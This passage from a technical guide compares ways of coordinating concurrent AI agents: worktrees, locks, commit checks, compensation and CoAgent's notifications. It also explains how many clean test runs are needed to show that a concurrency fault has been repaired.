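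### Giving each agent its own workspace

A common repair for coding agents is to give each one a separate copy of the code and merge the copies later. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system that works this way. A manager agent works out which parts of the code depend on each other and assigns only parts whose dependencies are finished. Each engineer agent works in a Git worktree, a separate folder with its own branch, and runs the relevant tests before submitting. If its changes clash with the main version, the engineer agent fetches the latest code, resolves the clash and submits again.

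The 63.3 and 55.5 percent figures that Yang and colleagues cite come from runs of this system in which two engineer agents reproduced research papers. Geng and Neubig also had four agents write Python libraries. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the library test with a newer model and added their own system, STORM. In the shared workspace, the manager only told the agents to keep to different files.

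| Test | Single agent | Shared workspace | Worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% | |
| Python libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% | |
| Python libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 65.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |

Worktrees helped in the original tests but not with the newer model. Team results also vary for reasons unrelated to isolation. One CAID run passed 8.7 percent of a library's tests and another passed 34.3 percent, a gap largely due to the manager in the worse run never assigning a file that other parts depended on. On the library tasks, CAID with Sonnet 4.5 cost more than four times as much as a single agent and took more than twice as long, partly because it merged and tested changes one at a time.

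Giving agents separate copies of a repository postpones conflicts until their changes are merged. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test merge of 716 pairs of agents' pull requests, in which 23 percent of the pairs had conflicting text. The usual rate is probably lower, because the sample included extra pairs from different agent products, which conflicted more often.

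Code edits can be incompatible even when their text merges automatically. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used a data structure that always combines simultaneous edits into one document. All 600 runs produced a merged document, but an inspection of 60 suggested that 5 to 10 percent had conflicts in meaning, such as two declarations of the same item. The paper also reports much higher rates for some tasks, so the figure is very uncertain.

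A check before the merge can catch some of these conflicts. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that brings other agents' changes into the workspace, then runs a command such as a compiler check before changing the main files. The check could catch the call to the old name f_A. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes an earlier check, in which agents declare what they intend to change before they write anything.

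*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that agents running in separate worktrees still share ports, databases and external services unless the team separates those too.

### Locks and conflict checks

With two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it changes, and keeps them all until it finishes its task. Locking an item only during each call doesn't work, because other agents can still act between a read and the write that relies on it. When Mohammadi and colleagues tried this, agents running a real model committed as many conflicting changes as they did without locks.

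Locks held for the whole task caused the deadlock in the canary workload. The deadlock occurred after about 16 seconds, wiped out all of B's work and left B suspended for about 21 seconds. The run took 53.1 seconds, while running the two agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds.

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks. When an agent finishes, the software checks whether another agent has changed anything the first agent read. If so, the software discards the first agent's work and restarts that agent. In the canary workload, B began by examining the whole cluster, so all three of A's repairs conflicted with what B had read. B lost about 32 seconds of work, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

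Before every write to a file, STORM checks whether any file the agent has read has since changed. If one has, STORM rejects the write and returns the current version of the target file and a list of outdated dependencies. It then briefly reserves the target file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's writes.

A rejected write wastes much less work than a restarted task, which may explain STORM's high score. Its agents could also see each other's changes as they worked, so the check may be only part of the reason. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM passed more tests in total than a single agent did, but its average score per library was lower.

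These checks also depend on knowing what each agent read. Lyu and colleagues note that S-Bus, another of Khan's systems, could not detect 74 percent of the reads in a coding workload.

### Reversing actions and holding them back

A repair on a live cluster may need compensating actions because there is no private copy to discard. Before each change, the system saves what it needs to undo that change, such as a service's previous settings. If the agent's work has to be abandoned, the system undoes the changes, starting with the most recent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can unsend an email, and that reversing one agent's changes may require coordination with other agents that have acted in the meantime.

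Atomix holds back irreversible actions until the agent's unit of work is final. In 500 trials where no email should have been sent, compensation alone let 400 emails through and Atomix let none through. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have been sent. But when Mohammadi and colleagues gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of 500 invalid emails were sent. The engineer therefore has to test the labels as well as the mechanism.

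### How CoAgent corrects an outdated plan

Locks and restarts treat every conflict as serious. CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, instead has the affected agent judge whether a change matters and correct only the actions that depended on it:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. The final result should match a run in which they worked one at a time in that order.
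2. Every tool declares which items it reads and changes.
3. When an agent reads an item, it sees changes by agents earlier in the order but not by later ones.
4. Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent's change arrives late, CoAgent reverses later agents' changes to that item where necessary, applies the late change and then restores the others.
5. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notification to the later agent's next prompt. The agent decides whether its plan still holds and corrects any affected actions.
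6. An irreversible action waits until every earlier agent has finished.

The fixed order prevents endless corrections. Suppose one agent has to set $x$ to half of $y$, and another has to set $y$ to half of $x$. If each were notified whenever the other changed its number, they would halve the numbers forever. With a fixed order, only the later agent responds, and it soon finishes.

In the canary workload, A's repair of geo took effect at 15.7 seconds, and B received a notification that the image had changed. B reread the image and corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. The run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than without coordination.

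Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten workloads, five from a simulated office and five from a Kubernetes cluster. Each workload gave two agents running DeepSeek v4 flash tasks chosen to conflict, and was run ten times per method. A trial passed if its final state matched the result of running the agents one after the other, in either order, as judged by handwritten conditions. The table gives speed and token use relative to running the agents one at a time.

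| Method | Trials passed | Speed | Token cost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5× | About the same | Wrong final states |
| Locks held to the end | Far more than 13% | 1.04× | Substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Checks at commit | Far more than 13% | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | Within 5% of the serial runs | 1.4× | 1.15× | Misjudged notifications in 5 of 100 trials |

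CoAgent's guarantee depends on three assumptions. Each agent must be able to do its task correctly when it works alone. Every action must go through a tool that declares its effects accurately, and the agent must read its notifications before it acts again. Finally, a notified agent must judge correctly whether the reported change matters and repair everything that depended on it.

The assumption about judgement failed in 5 of 100 trials. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 11 percent. A better model may lower the rate, but larger teams have more conflicts to judge. In the earlier example, fifty agents have about 1.2 conflicts per run. If agents mishandled 5 percent of those, about 6 percent of runs would still fail. That is much better than 71 percent, but at that rate, ten clean runs in a row would happen more than half the time.

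Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on workloads with at most two agents. They also define correctness for independent agents, not for the sub-agents of one orchestrator, so it is unknown how well CoAgent would work in a large swarm.

### Why Khan found lower costs

Khan measured much lower token overhead for the classical methods. On three small workloads, comparing separate sessions showed no detectable increase in token use from checks at commit, but a more closely matched comparison showed an increase of about 8 percent on one workload. Locks raised token use on the support-ticket workload by 62 percent with GPT-4o and 124 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made little difference on the other two.

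The two papers differ mainly in how much work a conflict wastes. In Khan's tests, an abort meant repeating at most one model response, whereas in Lyu and colleagues' tests it meant restarting an agent's whole task. Khan's systems also saved money by leaving out some work. In the editing workload, both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session.

When Khan created more conflicts, with up to 16 agents writing to one item, the cost of the commit checks rose in proportion to the share of operations that aborted:

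$$\text{extra tokens} \approx 108\% \times \text{abort rate}.$$

Token use therefore roughly doubled at the highest abort rate, 0.93. That is close to the 1.83 times in Lyu and colleagues' tests, so the papers' results for heavily contended work differ less than their headline figures do.

According to Yang and colleagues, smaller transactions lose less work in a conflict but add overhead. An engineer who checks for conflicts at commit should therefore have the agents commit after short pieces of work, unless several pieces must succeed or fail together.

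One of Khan's commit checks also left a small fault behind. It cut stale reads in the support-ticket workload from 33 to 3 percent of sessions, but missed cases in which an agent read something and passed its decision along without writing. With that fault still present, a test of twenty sessions would show no stale reads 54 percent of the time.

### How many clean runs are enough

The earlier formula for the number of runs needed to see a rare failure also works in reverse. It gives the highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with $N$ independent clean runs:

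$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when there are more than 30 cases.

| Clean runs | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a fault struck 5 percent of runs before the repair, the engineer needs 59 clean runs for good evidence that the failure rate has fallen. If it struck 71 percent, three clean runs are enough to show a change, but they are still compatible with a failure rate of 60 percent. The engineer should therefore choose the number of runs based on the failure rate the team can accept, not the rate before the repair.

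Mohammadi and colleagues found no violations in 100 runs and rightly reported that the true rate could be as high as 3.7 percent. This is higher than the formula's 3 percent because they used a two-sided confidence interval, which is stricter here.

The runs count as evidence only if they recreate the conditions of the failure. They need the peak fan-out and the original workload, checkpoint interval and level of observation. The engineer should therefore remove any logging or approval steps added during the diagnosis. Each run should start from a fresh state with empty queues.

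The engineer should mix in some runs of the old version over the same days. If the old version has also stopped failing, a change in the model or an outside service may explain the improvement. For a rare fault, the engineer can run the old version through the gateway in the order that triggered the failure, since waiting for a natural failure could take another 59 runs.

Proving a repair at full scale can be very expensive. Fifty-nine projects the size of Carlini's compiler would cost nearly $1.2 million. Testing on a shorter task with the same number of parallel agents and the same kinds of conflict costs less, but it can't rule out faults that appear only after many hours.

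### Returning to full load in stages

The engineer can begin with the saved orders that caused failures, which need only two or three agents. Each becomes a regression test that the old version should fail and the repaired version should pass. If the canary order used to fail in eight of ten runs, ten runs without a failure are enough to show a real change. These tests cover only known conflicts, so they supplement the runs at full load.

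A good repair may make the failing order impossible. If the repair adds a lock on the list of services, for example, the gateway could wait forever for B to create the canary while A holds the lock. The test should detect that B is waiting for the lock, let A continue, and check the final state when both agents have finished.

Every run, small or large, should end with the same automatic checks on the final state. The engineer should also track rejected writes, restarts and waiting times, because a repair can remove a conflict but cause overload.

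The fan-out can then rise in steps. The table uses the earlier example and assumes a repair that did nothing:

| Agents | Runs | Chance of seeing the old fault at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 6% |
| 10 | 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 10 | 85% |
| 50 | 59 | More than 99.9% |

The smaller stages are meant to reveal new problems before fifty agents can do much damage, but they provide little evidence that the old fault is gone.

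A repair's side effects can also grow with the number of agents. When Mohammadi and colleagues used one lock for whole workflows, the average wait rose from 45 milliseconds with four agents to 105 with eight, even though the agents worked on different orders. CAID's score on the library tasks fell when Geng and Neubig went from four engineer agents to eight, but STORM's score rose from 71.3 to 87.1 percent as Liu, Chen and colleagues raised the agent limit from two to eight. None of these studies tested a repair with more than 16 agents running a real model, so a repair meant for fifty agents has to be tested with fifty.

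Before the first run, the engineer should write down when to stop:

- Any failed check on the final state stops the increase. The engineer saves the recording, returns to the previous fan-out and diagnoses the failure.
- A drop of more than 10 percent in completed work, or a sharp rise in waiting or restarts, also stops it. The exact limits depend on the task.
- The test ends successfully after 59 clean runs with fifty agents, if the team can accept a failure rate of up to 5 percent.
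- Any change to the repair resets the count to zero.

The team can decide in advance to allow one failure, but it then needs 93 runs to support the same 5 percent limit. If the team instead kept testing until it got 59 clean runs in a row and ignored the earlier failures, a faulty system would eventually pass.

A system that passes the test and completes 100 runs a day could still fail up to five times a day within the 5 percent limit. The team should therefore keep the final-state checks and the temporary recording buffer in production, hold back irreversible actions where possible, and add each new failing order to the regression tests.
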